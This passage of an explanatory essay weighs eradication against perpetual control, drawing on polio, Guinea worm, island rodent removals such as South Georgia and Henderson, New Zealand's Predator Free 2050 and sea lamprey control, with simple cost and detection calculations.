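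Since 2021, vaccinators have used a redesigned type 2 oral vaccine that is much less likely to revert to a form that can cause paralysis. It has started some outbreaks, but probably far fewer than the older vaccine would have caused. Health services will eventually have to withdraw the oral vaccines for types 1 and 3 too.

### Missed deadlines and shrinking budgets

The polio campaign missed its 2000 target and later set targets of 2005, 2012, 2018 and 2026. In October 2025, the goal was to certify the end of wild polio by 2027 and of vaccine-derived type 2 by 2029, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. Certifiers have normally wanted about three years without wild poliovirus. Even a two-year wait starting in December 2026 would run past the end of 2027, so the campaign will miss the 2027 target too.

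Donors have become harder to persuade. Particle News' *Funding squeeze tests late stage polio fight* reports a 30% cut in the initiative's budget for 2026 and a shortfall of $1.7 billion through 2029. Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign* records that donors pledged $1.9 billion at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. That would cover the shortfall if all of it is new money and the donors pay.

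Spending on polio will continue after eradication. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* describes a strategy, presented to the World Health Assembly in May 2026, that calls for sustained funding for detection and response "long after the last case is found". Countries will also need to keep using injected vaccine for years. Some laboratories and vaccine manufacturers will keep the virus, so the body that certifies eradication has a working group on containment, listed in the initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026). Polio's guard cost, g in the break-even formula, will therefore be much larger than smallpox's.

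### Would control have been better?

The argument for controlling polio instead of eradicating it was strongest in the mid-2000s, when the first two deadlines had passed and there were still 1,000 to 2,000 cases a year. In 2006 Arita, Nakane and Fenner argued in *Science* that the world should move from eradication to "effective control". Their view carried weight because Arita had led the smallpox programme in its final years and Fenner had written its history. They doubted that polio could be eradicated as smallpox had been, given its silent infections and the problems with the oral vaccine. In 2009 the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued in *The Lancet* that the effort going into the last polio cases could do more good elsewhere.

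In their 2007 paper *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, Thompson and Tebbens pointed out that critics of eradication were comparing its high cost with a vague idea of control. They therefore worked out what control would involve in low-income countries over 20 years.

| Policy | Cost over 20 years, discounted | Expected paralytic cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 |
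| Control that keeps cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 |

No way of controlling polio was both cheap and effective. Keeping cases near their level at the time required repeated mass campaigns with no end date. Thompson and Tebbens found that eradication, if technically achievable, would bring fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if finishing it took several billion dollars more.

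Their other main finding concerned what they called wavering commitment. If officials judge a campaign by its cost per case prevented this year, it looks like poor value when cases are few, so they cut its funding. Unprotected children then accumulate until there is a large outbreak, and officials restore the funding. In the model, based on northern India, this cycle led to more cases and higher total costs than a steady effort, and it never achieved eradication. Even a small reduction in vaccination could cause a large outbreak.

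A rough calculation shows how quickly polio can regain the ability to spread after a budget cut. Imagine an area with a million births a year, where polio spreads only among the five million children under five and has an R0 of 10. The virus can spread when more than 10% of these children, or 500,000, are unprotected. If vaccinators miss 5% of each year's newborns, the number of unprotected children stays at 250,000. If a budget cut raises the share missed to 20%, 200,000 unprotected children are added each year while only 50,000 turn five, so the total passes 500,000 in less than two years. There may be no cases for most of that time, so the cut can look harmless.

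In 2003, political and religious leaders in several northern Nigerian states halted polio vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The boycott lasted less than a year in most places, but the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of polio.

Later events partly support each side. India, which many experts had considered the hardest place to stop polio, had its last wild case in January 2011, which would have been unlikely under a policy of control. But the campaign has continued for almost two decades since the 2007 paper and has cost well over $10 billion more, which is more than "several billion" suggests. In effect, the world has paid for something like the expensive form of control, and since 2011 has had fewer cases than the 1,500 a year that Thompson and Tebbens expected from it. The comparison is loose because their estimate covered different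 costs, but it suggests that money spent on an unfinished eradication campaign is not wasted.

What has already been spent should not affect the decision to continue. Suppose another year of the campaign costs k more than control would, and brings a probability λ of success, which is worth a dividend of B. If these numbers stay the same from year to year, continuing is worthwhile when:

λB > k, or λ > k/B

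If a campaign cost $0.5 billion a year (k) and eradication were worth $10 billion (B), a 5% chance of success each year would be enough to break even, but success would take 20 years on average. A campaign can therefore be worth continuing every year even if decades without success disappoint its donors.

The missed deadlines are evidence about λ, the annual chance of finishing. If that chance had been 20% in each of the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, the probability of failing every year would have been about 0.4%, compared with 28% if it had been 5%. These calculations treat the years as independent, which they are not, because the same obstacles persist from one year to the next. Even so, the record fits 5% much better than 20%. The case for continuing now depends more on the size of the dividend than on finishing soon, and polio's large guard cost reduces that dividend.

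### Guinea worm in dogs

Guinea worm looked like an easier target. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a female worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, usually on the leg. Many patients relieve the burning by putting the leg in a pond, where the worm releases its larvae.

Guinea worm disease has no vaccine or curative drug, so the campaign, which the Carter Center has led since 1986, depends on breaking the worm's life cycle with simple measures. Villagers strain their drinking water through cloth, health workers treat ponds with a larvicide, and patients stay out of the water until the worm is gone. There were an estimated 3.5 million cases in 1986. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten human cases in 2025, the fewest ever.

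Experts had thought Guinea worm could be eradicated partly because people seemed to be the only host that mattered. The disease reappeared in Chad in 2010, after a decade with no recorded cases. In 2012 health workers noticed worms coming out of dogs, and genetic tests showed that they were the same species that infects people. The number of infected dogs found in Chad rose to almost 2,000 in 2019, when the country had fewer than 50 human cases. Some of the rise reflected better searching, because villagers received rewards for reporting infected dogs. Cats can also carry the worm, as can baboons in Ethiopia.

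The human cases in Chad were also puzzling because they were scattered along the Chari river, with few of the village outbreaks that a shared pond usually produces. In 2014 Eberhard and colleagues suggested that people and dogs were picking up the larvae by eating fish or other aquatic animals. Fishing communities along the river discard large quantities of fish guts, which dogs eat. If this hypothesis is right, filtering drinking water will not be enough to stop transmission.

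The Guinea worm campaign has since had to control infections in animals as well as people. Owners in Chad tie up infected dogs to keep them out of the water, and villagers bury or burn fish guts. These measures have substantially reduced infections among Chad's dogs, so animal hosts have not made eradication impossible. But health workers worldwide still found about 660 infected animals in 2024, compared with 15 human cases. Cameroon has become one of the countries with the most infected animals, although it has hardly any human cases.

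The falling number of human Guinea worm cases is a poor guide to how close the campaign is to eradication. Human cases could reach zero while the worm continued to circulate in dogs, and people would catch it again once precautions stopped. WHO now certifies countries only if they show that animals are also free of infection. The target date for eradication was originally 1995 and is now 2030.

Even with rewards for reporting Guinea worm, health workers will find a smaller share of infections in animals than in people, because animals cannot report their own symptoms and baboons have no owners to do it for them. In the final stage of the campaign, workers will mostly search for worms and find none, and someone will have to decide how strongly those results show that transmission has stopped.

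### How much an empty search proves

No search can prove that an organism is gone, but repeated searches can make its survival unlikely. Let π be the probability, before any searching, that some of the organism survives. Let s be the probability that a single survey would detect it if it did. If n surveys are independent, there are two ways for all of them to find nothing. Either the organism survives and every survey misses it, which has a probability of π(1 − s)^n, or it is gone, which has a probability of 1 − π. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it survives after n empty surveys is:

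π(1 − s)^n / [π(1 − s)^n + 1 − π]

Suppose survival and absence are equally likely before any surveys, and each survey has a 30% chance of detecting survivors if there are any. The chance that ten surveys would all miss existing survivors is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. If all ten surveys find none, the probability of survival falls to about 2.7%.

| Starting chance of survival (π) | Detection per survey (s) | Empty surveys (n) | Remaining chance of survival |
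|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 20 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 26% |

The result is very sensitive to s, which falls as survivors become fewer. If a survey has a 7% chance of finding any particular animal, it has about a 30% chance of finding at least one of five, but only a 7% chance of finding a single survivor. After ten surveys that find nothing, there would still be a 33% chance that the single survivor is there. Searches that nearly rule out a small group are therefore only weak evidence that no single animal remains. This matters most for species in which one pregnant female can start a new population. Teams that clear rats from islands sometimes find survivors after a long period without detections.

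The assumption that surveys are independent matters even more. Suppose that, if the organism survives, there is a 10% chance that it is somewhere the surveyors never go. In the first example, ten empty surveys would then leave an 11% chance of survival instead of 2.7%. More surveys of the same kind could never reduce it below about 9%, because they would all miss the same place. Nigeria had this problem before 2016, when another year of searching accessible districts would have revealed little about villages under Boko Haram's control. A single survey of those villages, or tests on people who had fled them, would have been more informative.

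### When to stop looking

A very low probability of survival is not enough to decide whether to keep searching. Managers have often used a fixed standard, such as 95% or 99% confidence, or waited a set number of years. In *Optimal eradication*, a 2006 paper on invasive plants, Regan and colleagues argued instead that managers should stop when another survey would cost more than the damage it could be expected to prevent.

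The calculation starts from the last sighting. Plants may persist unseen as seeds in the soil, so an infestation escapes notice in a given year if it survives and the survey misses it. The probability of both is r. If a seed bank has an 87.5% chance of lasting another year and the survey has an 80% chance of missing the plant, r is 0.875 × 0.8, or 0.7. The chance that the plant survives n years of surveys without being seen is r^n.

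If each survey costs a, and stopping too early leads to an escape that costs E, the expected total cost of stopping after n empty surveys is roughly:

an + E × r^n

The first term grows with every survey while the second shrinks, and it is best to stop when the total is lowest. After n empty surveys, one more is worthwhile as long as E × r^n × (1 − r) is greater than a. If someone finds the plant, the count of empty surveys restarts at zero.

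If r is 0.7, a survey costs $10,000 and an escape costs $1 million, managers should stop after ten empty surveys. If an escape would cost $10 million, they should stop after 16. Ten times the damage justifies only six more surveys because each one reduces the remaining risk by 30%. Managers should therefore accept a remaining risk of 2.8% in the first case but only 0.3% in the second, so no single level of confidence is right for every organism.

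Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of this kind gave nearly the same answer as an exact method that works backwards through every possible sequence of findings. They applied it to bitterweed, a North American plant that had invaded part of Queensland, Australia, where managers had searched for longer than the calculation required.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of r and E, and managers often have to guess both. Polio is especially difficult because E grows over time. If health services stop vaccinating while the virus survives somewhere, the population will still be mostly immune if an outbreak occurs in the first year, but an outbreak ten years later will have ten years' worth of unprotected children to infect. This makes a long wait before ending vaccination easy to justify, even though every extra year costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

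## Rats on islands and the limits of scale

Islands make up about 5% of the world's land but account for 61% of extinctions since the 1500s. Invasive species are the main cause of wildlife loss on islands, according to *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022). Rats and mice arrived with Polynesian settlers and later with European ships, and probably now live in more than 80% of the world's archipelagos. They eat the eggs and chicks of birds that nest on the ground or in burrows.

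Animals targeted in an island campaign usually cannot cross the surrounding water, an advantage that the polio and Guinea worm programmes lack. Conservation agencies have used this isolation to kill every rat or mouse on hundreds of islands.

### Six criteria for vertebrate pests

In 1995, the Australian government scientists Bomford and O'Brien published six criteria for choosing between eradication and continuing control. Their paper, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, applies the criteria to goats and rabbits across the mainland and to foxes in a single nature reserve.

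| Criterion | Goats, mainland | Rabbits, mainland | Foxes, one reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal is faster than replacement at every density | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| No immigration | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Every breeding animal is at risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Managers can detect animals at low density | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Discounted benefits and costs favour eradication | Probably not | No | Probably |
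| Social and political conditions are suitable | Uncertain | Probably | Yes |

The attempt will fail unless all of the first three criteria are met. The other three determine whether eradication is better than control.

The first criterion is hard to meet. A goat population that hunters have thinned can grow by 75% a year, because the survivors have more to eat. Hunters must kill 43% of the animals each year (1 − 1/1.75) just to keep numbers steady. The work also gets slower as animals become scarce. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 30 km², the campaign against goats took 12 years, and finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days. The survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and their birth rate doubled as the vegetation recovered.

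The third criterion is not met if some animals avoid traps or refuse bait, because they survive and breed. Using several methods can help. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, teams removed possums with traps, poison and trained dogs.

Small, remote islands can meet the criteria because teams can cover all the ground quickly and no new animals walk in afterwards. On a continent, one of these conditions is usually missing. In New South Wales, for example, baiting cleared foxes from a reserve of about 200 km² for A$18,000, but keeping out young foxes from the surrounding farms then cost about A$16,000 a year.

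But isolation alone is not enough to make eradication possible. Australia's rabbits meet the immigration criterion because sea surrounds the continent, but they are too numerous, and too hard to find when scarce, to eradicate. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

### The record on islands

Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, treating each species on an island as a separate attempt. They report a success rate of 88%.

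For this figure, an attempt counted as a success if the species was declared absent from the whole island, and as a failure if some animals survived the operation. Spatz and colleagues left out unfinished attempts and those in which the species was removed but later came back. The last column below adds the reinvaded islands back into the total.

| Target | Cleared, not reinvaded | Cleared, then reinvaded | Failed | Published success rate | Share still clear |
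|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Hoofed animals except pigs | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | 90% |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

The published rate is a fair measure of how well the killing works. The last column is more useful to a government that wants to know whether its island will stay free of rats, because rats later returned after one in five successful removals. Goats rarely return because they cannot swim far or hide in cargo.

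Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that conservation projects under-report failures, although they expect this to have little effect on the overall success rate. If only half of all failures had reached the database, the true rate would be 79% instead of 88%.

The median island cleared of rats covered about ten hectares, so the 88% success rate mainly reflects places that a small team can cross on foot in minutes. The rate was lower on inhabited islands, at 82%. Teams moved on to larger islands once helicopters replaced people carrying bait by hand, but the overall success rate did not fall.

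### South Georgia

The largest of these operations took place on South Georgia, a mountainous British territory in the South Atlantic. The island is 170 km long, and ice covers more than half of it. Rats and mice occupied 1,068 km², more than eight times the area of Macquarie Island, the previous record. This also exceeds the combined area of all 545 successful rat removals in Spatz and colleagues' table, a total that evidently excludes South Georgia.

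The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small Scottish charity, could not bait all of South Georgia in one season. On most islands this would have ruled out eradication, because rats from the untreated part would have moved back into the rest. But the island's glaciers reach the sea, and rodents cannot cross them. Martin and Richardson (2019), in *Rodent eradication scaled up*, explain that the glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so each cleared area would stay clear while the team raised money for the next.

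Helicopters spread cereal pellets containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. The team treated 128 km² in 2011 as a trial, then 580 km² in 2013 and 360 km² in 2015. After the trial, they had two years to check that the method worked and that bird populations could withstand it. They also had reason to hurry, because the retreating glaciers would eventually let rats into new areas.

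Martin's *Leading the way to Marion* gives the cost as £7.5 million, or about £70 per hectare. The island's government says in *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice* that £10 million was raised.

The South Georgia Heritage Trust declared South Georgia free of rodents in May 2018, more than two years after the last baiting, by which time even a few survivors should have bred to detectable numbers. According to the Government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands' *South Georgia Heritage Trust Declares South Georgia Rodent Free* (2018), searchers checked 4,600 wax tags for tooth marks and covered more than 2,400 km with the help of three trained dogs. They found no sign of rodents.

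There had been one scare, in October 2014, more than three years after the trial, when someone found the tracks of a single rat in fresh snow near the main base, where two ships had just unloaded. Staff spread bait around the base and saw no further sign of it. Martin and Richardson think the rat probably came ashore from one of the ships, since wild rats seldom live more than three years and monitoring had found no others. Dogs now inspect ships and cargo bound for the island, an expense that will continue as long as ships visit.

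### Survivors on Henderson, Gough and Lord Howe

On Henderson, an uninhabited 43 km² island in the South Pacific, a similar operation in August 2011 failed. Rats were killing about 95% of petrel chicks within a week of hatching. Helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of brodifacoum bait at a cost of about £1.5 million. Nick Torr, one of the managers, later told National Geographic (2016) that it had been "a textbook operation". Staff saw no rats during the three months they stayed on the island, but a visitor saw one in March 2012.

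*Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) compared the genes of rats caught on Henderson before and after the baiting operation with those of rats from other Pacific islands. The rats caught afterwards matched the original Henderson population, which ruled out reinvasion. The frequencies of gene variants had shifted about as much as they would if 60 to 80 animals had survived. Henderson had 50,000 to 100,000 rats before the operation, so the bait had killed roughly 99.9% of them. If the survivors tripled in number every generation, 80 rats would become 58,000 after six generations.

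A simple calculation shows how little room for error there is. If each of N animals independently has a probability q of surviving, the chance that none survives is:

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)

If each of 80,000 rats has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, about 80 can be expected to survive, and the chance of killing them all is practically zero. For a 95% chance of success, each rat's chance of surviving could be no more than about one in 1.6 million. An operation cannot rely on luck to achieve such odds, so it must leave no group of rats with a realistic chance of avoiding the poison, as Bomford and O'Brien's third criterion requires.

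The reason some of Henderson's rats avoided the bait is still uncertain. Resistance is unlikely, because every one of their descendants given a moderate dose in tests died. Reviewers found no gaps in bait coverage and no faulty batches. The leading explanation is that some rats preferred other food. A drought had ended a few months earlier, and the island had more fruit than the planners expected. Researchers later offered 30 captive rats coconut, fruit, nuts and non-toxic pellets for three days, and 11 ate no pellets. This shows that some Henderson rats will ignore bait when they have other food, but nobody knows where the survivors of 2011 lived or what they ate.

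Mice on Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, had learned to feed on live seabird chicks. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, led an attempt to remove the mice in 2021. BBC News' *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice* reported that a camera trap later filmed a survivor. Nearly all mouse eradication attempts since 2007 had succeeded, so this failure and another in 2023 on Midway Atoll, in the North Pacific, surprised specialists.

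At a workshop in November 2023 they considered three explanations, which Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, assess:

| Explanation | Evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some mice could not get enough bait | Slugs ate bait on Gough, and cockroaches and isopods did on Midway | More bait |
| Some mice would not eat enough bait | On both islands mice had learned to eat seabirds | Bait containing protein |
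| The bait was too weak | Mice need more poison for their weight than rats do, and they nibble | A stronger dose |

The workshop found support for the first two explanations and considered the third inconclusive. Bait trials on Gough years earlier could have revealed the risk from slugs. But researchers attributed the missing bait to mice, partly because slugs feed at night, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Mice squeak through eradication attempt on Gough Island*. Springer and colleagues add that many projects have "planned for success" and collected too little data during the operation to explain a failure.

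The failed operation on Gough still brought some temporary relief. It left far fewer mice, and RSPB's *MacGillivray's Prions* (2023) reports that these small seabirds bred well in 2022–23, although mice had begun to attack them again. In the break-even formula, this benefit reduces F, the extra harm from failure, but it must be weighed against the damage to donors' confidence, which Springer and colleagues consider serious. The partners intend to try again.

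Managers eventually eradicated rodents from 14 of 17 islands where an earlier operation had failed. They had found operational faults behind all the earlier failures and could correct them. Henderson is a harder case because reviewers found no obvious fault to correct.

Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, covers about 15 km² and has a few hundred residents, who were almost evenly divided over the plan to eradicate rats. In 2019 teams baited the settlement by hand and the mountains by helicopter. In April 2021 residents found live rats, including a pregnant female, and searchers then killed dozens more.

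These rats could have descended from a few survivors of the baiting or from animals that arrived with cargo. Survivors would point to gaps in the baiting and new arrivals to gaps in port inspections, so the island's next step depends on which it was. In either case, residents reported the rats early enough to give Lord Howe a chance to respond before the population had fully recovered, a chance Henderson did not have.

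### Objections to killing, and the replies

Poison spread from the air also kills animals other than rats. Henderson has a flightless rail that lives nowhere else, and all 16 radio-tracked rails died after the bait drop. About 93% of the wild population probably died, leaving around 500. The team had put 75 rails in captivity beforehand in case none survived in the wild. The population recovered within about three years, but the operation had put the species at risk and failed to eradicate the rats.

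On South Georgia, seven of the 30 breeding bird species suffered losses. Searchers found 21 radio-tagged pintail ducks again, 13 of them dead. To protect skuas, which are large scavenging seabirds, the team coated their eggs with oil on a nearby island to stop them hatching, so that the adults would migrate before the baiting. Martin and Richardson report that all the affected populations appear to have recovered within five years. They argue that these deaths should be compared with the much larger number that rats would have gone on causing forever.

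Removing one unwanted species can also help another. On islands with both rats and mice, managers usually target them together because mice may multiply once the rats are gone. Simberloff, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of biological invasions*, recommend studying a long-established invader's role in the ecosystem before removing it.

Another objection concerns the rats' welfare, because brodifacoum kills by internal bleeding, usually over several days. *Strategic animal welfare issues*, an article on the killing of wildlife, points out that unwanted vertebrates can feel pain and distress like any others, and that the welfare effects of most control methods are unknown.

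Defenders of eradication usually reply that it ends the killing that control would continue. To hold a herd of 1,000 goats steady when it grows by 75% a year, for example, managers must kill 750 every year. Within two years they will have killed more goats than the original herd contained. Robertson and colleagues similarly argue that a rapid lethal method may be more humane than longer control that affects more animals.

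This is a good argument for eradication over control, but only if eradication succeeds. The attempt on Henderson failed. It killed tens of thousands of rats, and the population was back to normal within about two years. The argument also does little to persuade people who oppose both policies. Advocates of "compassionate conservation", such as the ecologist Arian Wallach, hold that conservationists should first do no harm and that each animal matters for its own sake, whether native or introduced. Their critics reply that leaving rats alone also causes suffering, because rats eat petrel chicks alive.

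The disagreement is partly about whether people are more responsible for the deaths they cause than for those they allow, and partly about whether losing the last members of a species is worse than losing the same number of animals from a common one. Anyone who gives extinction special weight has a strong reason to support a well-planned island eradication. For anyone who doesn't, the case depends on how much suffering the rats would cause and how likely the operation is to succeed.

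Such objections can stop a campaign. When the US Navy tried to use helicopters to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island, California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy had to use non-lethal methods, which did not work.

### How feasibility changes with area

The best-known evidence on how area affects eradication comes from weeds. In *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) examined 53 infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

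| Area of infestation | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Eradication usually possible |
| 1–100 hectares | About one-third eradicated |
| 101–1,000 hectares | About one-quarter eradicated |
| Over 1,000 hectares | Eradication very unlikely with realistic resources |

*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin et al., 2014) found a similar pattern in 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries. Success depended on the size of the infested area and on how easily people could detect the species. Larger infestations cost more, but a programme's cost did not predict whether it succeeded.

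Rodents were eradicated from South Georgia even though they occupied more than 100 times the largest area in which weed eradication looked realistic in California. Weeds can leave seeds in the soil for years, so teams have to search the same ground repeatedly. Rats have to eat every day, and a helicopter can put bait within reach of every rat in a valley in a few hours. Area matters mainly because a larger one makes it harder to reach every individual before the survivors breed, and how much harder depends on the species and the method.

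Large infestations may be harder to eradicate partly because they have usually been present for longer and may have spread to awkward places. Simberloff and colleagues cite evidence from New Zealand that removing an introduced plant early costs on average 40 times less than trying to remove it once it is widespread. They also compare responses to the invasive seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia*. California began work within six months of finding it and eradicated it in two years for $7 million. Mediterranean countries delayed, and the seaweed spread over thousands of hectares, where no current method can remove it.

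When an area is too large to treat at once, managers have to divide it into blocks. Suppose there are 20 blocks, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed at the first attempt is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If barriers separate the blocks, as on South Georgia, managers can expect to repeat the work in two of them. Without barriers, animals from a failed block can spread back into the others.

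Larger blocks have less border to defend relative to their area. A square block 10 km across has 0.4 km of border for every square kilometre inside, and one 100 km across has 0.04 km. The cost of guarding each hectare therefore falls as a cleared area grows, even though clearing it becomes harder.

### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand is trying to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050, a goal its government adopted in 2016. The two main islands cover about 264,000 km², almost 250 times the area treated on South Georgia, and the country has more than five million people.

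At South Georgia's price of £70 per hectare, baiting New Zealand's two main islands once would cost about £1.8 billion. Russell and colleagues (2015), in *Predator-free New Zealand*, estimated NZ$9 billion over 50 years for the whole task. These are large sums, but a rich country could pay them over several decades. The method is a harder problem than the money, because nobody could spread brodifacoum by helicopter over cities, dairy farms and the habitat of native parrots. Teams need methods that work around people, pets and livestock, and they need to keep cleared land clear while predators remain on neighbouring land. The Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* states that managers must remove every individual and prevent reinvasion at the same time.

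Some local projects have succeeded. In Wellington, a community programme cleared rats, stoats and weasels from the Miramar Peninsula, a suburban area of about 20,000 people, by setting traps and bait stations in gardens and streets. The peninsula has water on three sides, so the team had only a narrow neck of land to defend. In South Westland, another project uses mountains, large rivers and the sea as barriers around a much larger area of forest and farmland. Both still depend on permanent detection and quick responses to new arrivals, so by the definitions used for diseases they have achieved elimination rather than eradication.

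For the whole country, the immigration criterion would be the easiest to meet, because once the last block was clear, the only border would be the ocean, which New Zealand could guard with inspections at ports. The first and third criteria are the obstacle, because no existing method puts every rat in a city or every stoat in a mountain range at risk. The programme aimed to find a scientific breakthrough by 2025 that could remove at least one of these predators from the mainland, but it missed that target. One candidate is a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and could spread infertility through a population. Researchers have shown that a version can work in laboratory mice, but nobody has released one in wild rodents.

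In 2025 the government closed Predator Free 2050 Limited, the state company that had funded many of the large projects, and moved its work to the Department of Conservation. That November the government added feral cats to the list of targets. This made the task larger and arguably harder to explain to the public, since many New Zealanders keep cats as pets. In 2026, ten years after the launch, all the original target species still live on both main islands.

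Linklater and Steer (2018), in *Predator Free 2050*, call the goal a flawed policy that draws money and attention away from better ways to protect native wildlife. Supporters reply that an ambitious goal attracts volunteers and donors whom routine trapping would not. Some people made a similar argument in the 1990s, saying that eradication should be an official aim, achievable or not, because enthusiasm for control would otherwise fade. Bomford and O'Brien objected that this argument ignores costs and benefits.

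The objection is strongest if managers spend heavily on removing the last few rats from places where they cannot stop rats from returning. It is weaker where the same traps and bait would be worth using for control alone, because native birds benefit from fewer predators even if the country never eradicates them. With present tools, most of the programme's value has to come from keeping predator numbers down, which lasts only as long as people keep setting traps.

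## How perpetual control works and how it lapses

People know how to reduce the numbers of most harmful organisms, including New Zealand's rats, but not how to eradicate them, so control is the only policy available. Control can also be the better choice where eradication might be possible.

### The case for control

Unlike an eradication campaign, a control programme doesn't have to reach every animal or patient. On Henderson Island, a few dozen surviving rats were enough to undo an eradication campaign. A farmer who kills 90% of the rats around a barn each autumn protects most of the grain that winter, and can ignore the few rats that are hardest to catch.

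Managers can also adjust the level of control. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission controls the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that has invaded North America's Great Lakes. It sets a target number of adult lampreys for each lake, based on years when fish had an acceptable number of lamprey wounds, and it has cut the target for Lake Michigan from 34,982 to 20,526 (*Sea Lamprey Abundances Spike After COVID-Related Travel Restrictions*, 2024). An eradication campaign's only target is zero, and missing it slightly may be as bad as missing it by a lot.

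Control also keeps open the option of attempting eradication later. In the original break-even example, the dividend was $1,800 million, the attempt cost $600 million and failure did $200 million of extra harm. With a 60% chance of success, the attempt has an expected net value of $400 million. If a new tool will raise the chance to 80% in ten years, an attempt then will be worth $800 million, or about $490 million today at a discount rate of 5%. Continuing control and waiting for the tool is therefore better than attempting eradication now, even though an attempt now has a positive expected value.

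Waiting makes sense only if the organism stays where it is and the present tools keep working. The malaria planners of 1955 did not expect DDT to keep working. Control can also break down if the work stops for a while or people no longer see why they should pay for it.

### Sea lampreys in the Great Lakes

Sea lampreys come from the Atlantic and reached the upper Great Lakes through shipping canals from 1921. A lamprey attaches to a larger fish, rasps a hole in its side and feeds on its blood. *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback* (Caroffino and Siefkes, 2026) reports that catches of lake trout fell by 98%. At their peak there were nearly 2.5 million lampreys, which the commission says killed 100 million pounds of fish a year. That weight is probably too high, because it assumes that every lamprey killed 40 pounds of fish, the most one can kill.

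The control method depends on the lamprey's life cycle. Larvae spend three to six years buried in stream beds. They then swim down to a lake, feed on fish for 12 to 18 months, and return to a stream to spawn and die. In 1957 researchers discovered a chemical, called a lampricide, that kills the larvae at concentrations that leave most other animals unharmed. One treatment can kill several years' worth of larvae, so crews do not have to treat every stream every year. They treat about 200 a year, according to MeatEater's *Study Finds that COVID Gave Lamprey an Upper Hand in Great Lakes*, and use barriers to keep adults out of others.

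Smithsonian magazine's *Bloodsucking Sea Lampreys Made a Comeback in the Great Lakes During Covid* puts the cost of controlling lampreys in the lakes at $15 million to $20 million a year. Lamprey numbers have fallen by 90% or more in most of the lakes, and in 2024 managers declared lake trout "fully restored" in Lake Superior.

The programme cannot eradicate lampreys with its present methods. Some larvae survive treatment and some adults get past the barriers. A single female can lay about 100,000 eggs, so a few survivors can repopulate a river. Lampreys also keep appearing in new streams, and in 2024 the commission reported newly infested ones around Lake Superior and Lake Ontario.

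The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted this work. Travel restrictions limited crews to about a third of the normal treatments in 2020 and three-quarters in 2021. Little harm showed at first, because the larvae that escaped treatment still had to grow up and feed before they returned to spawn. Adult numbers began to rise in 2022. In Lake Ontario, where the disruption was greatest, they went from around 5,000 to a peak of 60,000, and in Lake Superior from about 25,000 to 65,000.

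Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues (2025) used the interruption as a natural experiment in *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic corresponds to rapid increase* and found that lamprey numbers rose across the lakes after control fell. The evidence of damage to fish is more mixed. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission announced in *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025) that wounding had "skyrocketed", and wounds on Chinook and coho salmon in Lake Ontario did increase more than tenfold. But the researchers found only a weak association between reduced control and wounds on lake trout, the species that control had done most to save.

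No lake kept its normal level of treatment, so there was no proper comparison group. The Great Lakes Commission (2025), a separate body, notes that lampreys increased most in the lakes where control had fallen most, as one would expect if the missed treatments were the cause. Something similar had happened in the 1990s, when managers reduced their use of the main lampricide because of its price and public concern about pesticides, hoping that other methods would compensate. *Advances in the use of lampricides to control sea lampreys* reports that use had fallen 36% by 1999, and that both lampreys and wounds on lake trout increased throughout the Great Lakes.

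Caroffino and Siefkes estimate that the pandemic interruption caused nearly $270 million in economic losses, including almost $90 million in Lake Ontario. The missed treatments amounted to less than one normal year's work, which would have cost at most about $20 million. Caroffino works for Michigan's natural resources department and Siefkes for the commission, so both have an interest in showing that control is valuable. Even if the true loss were only a fifth of their estimate, it would still be more than twice the cost of the missed work.

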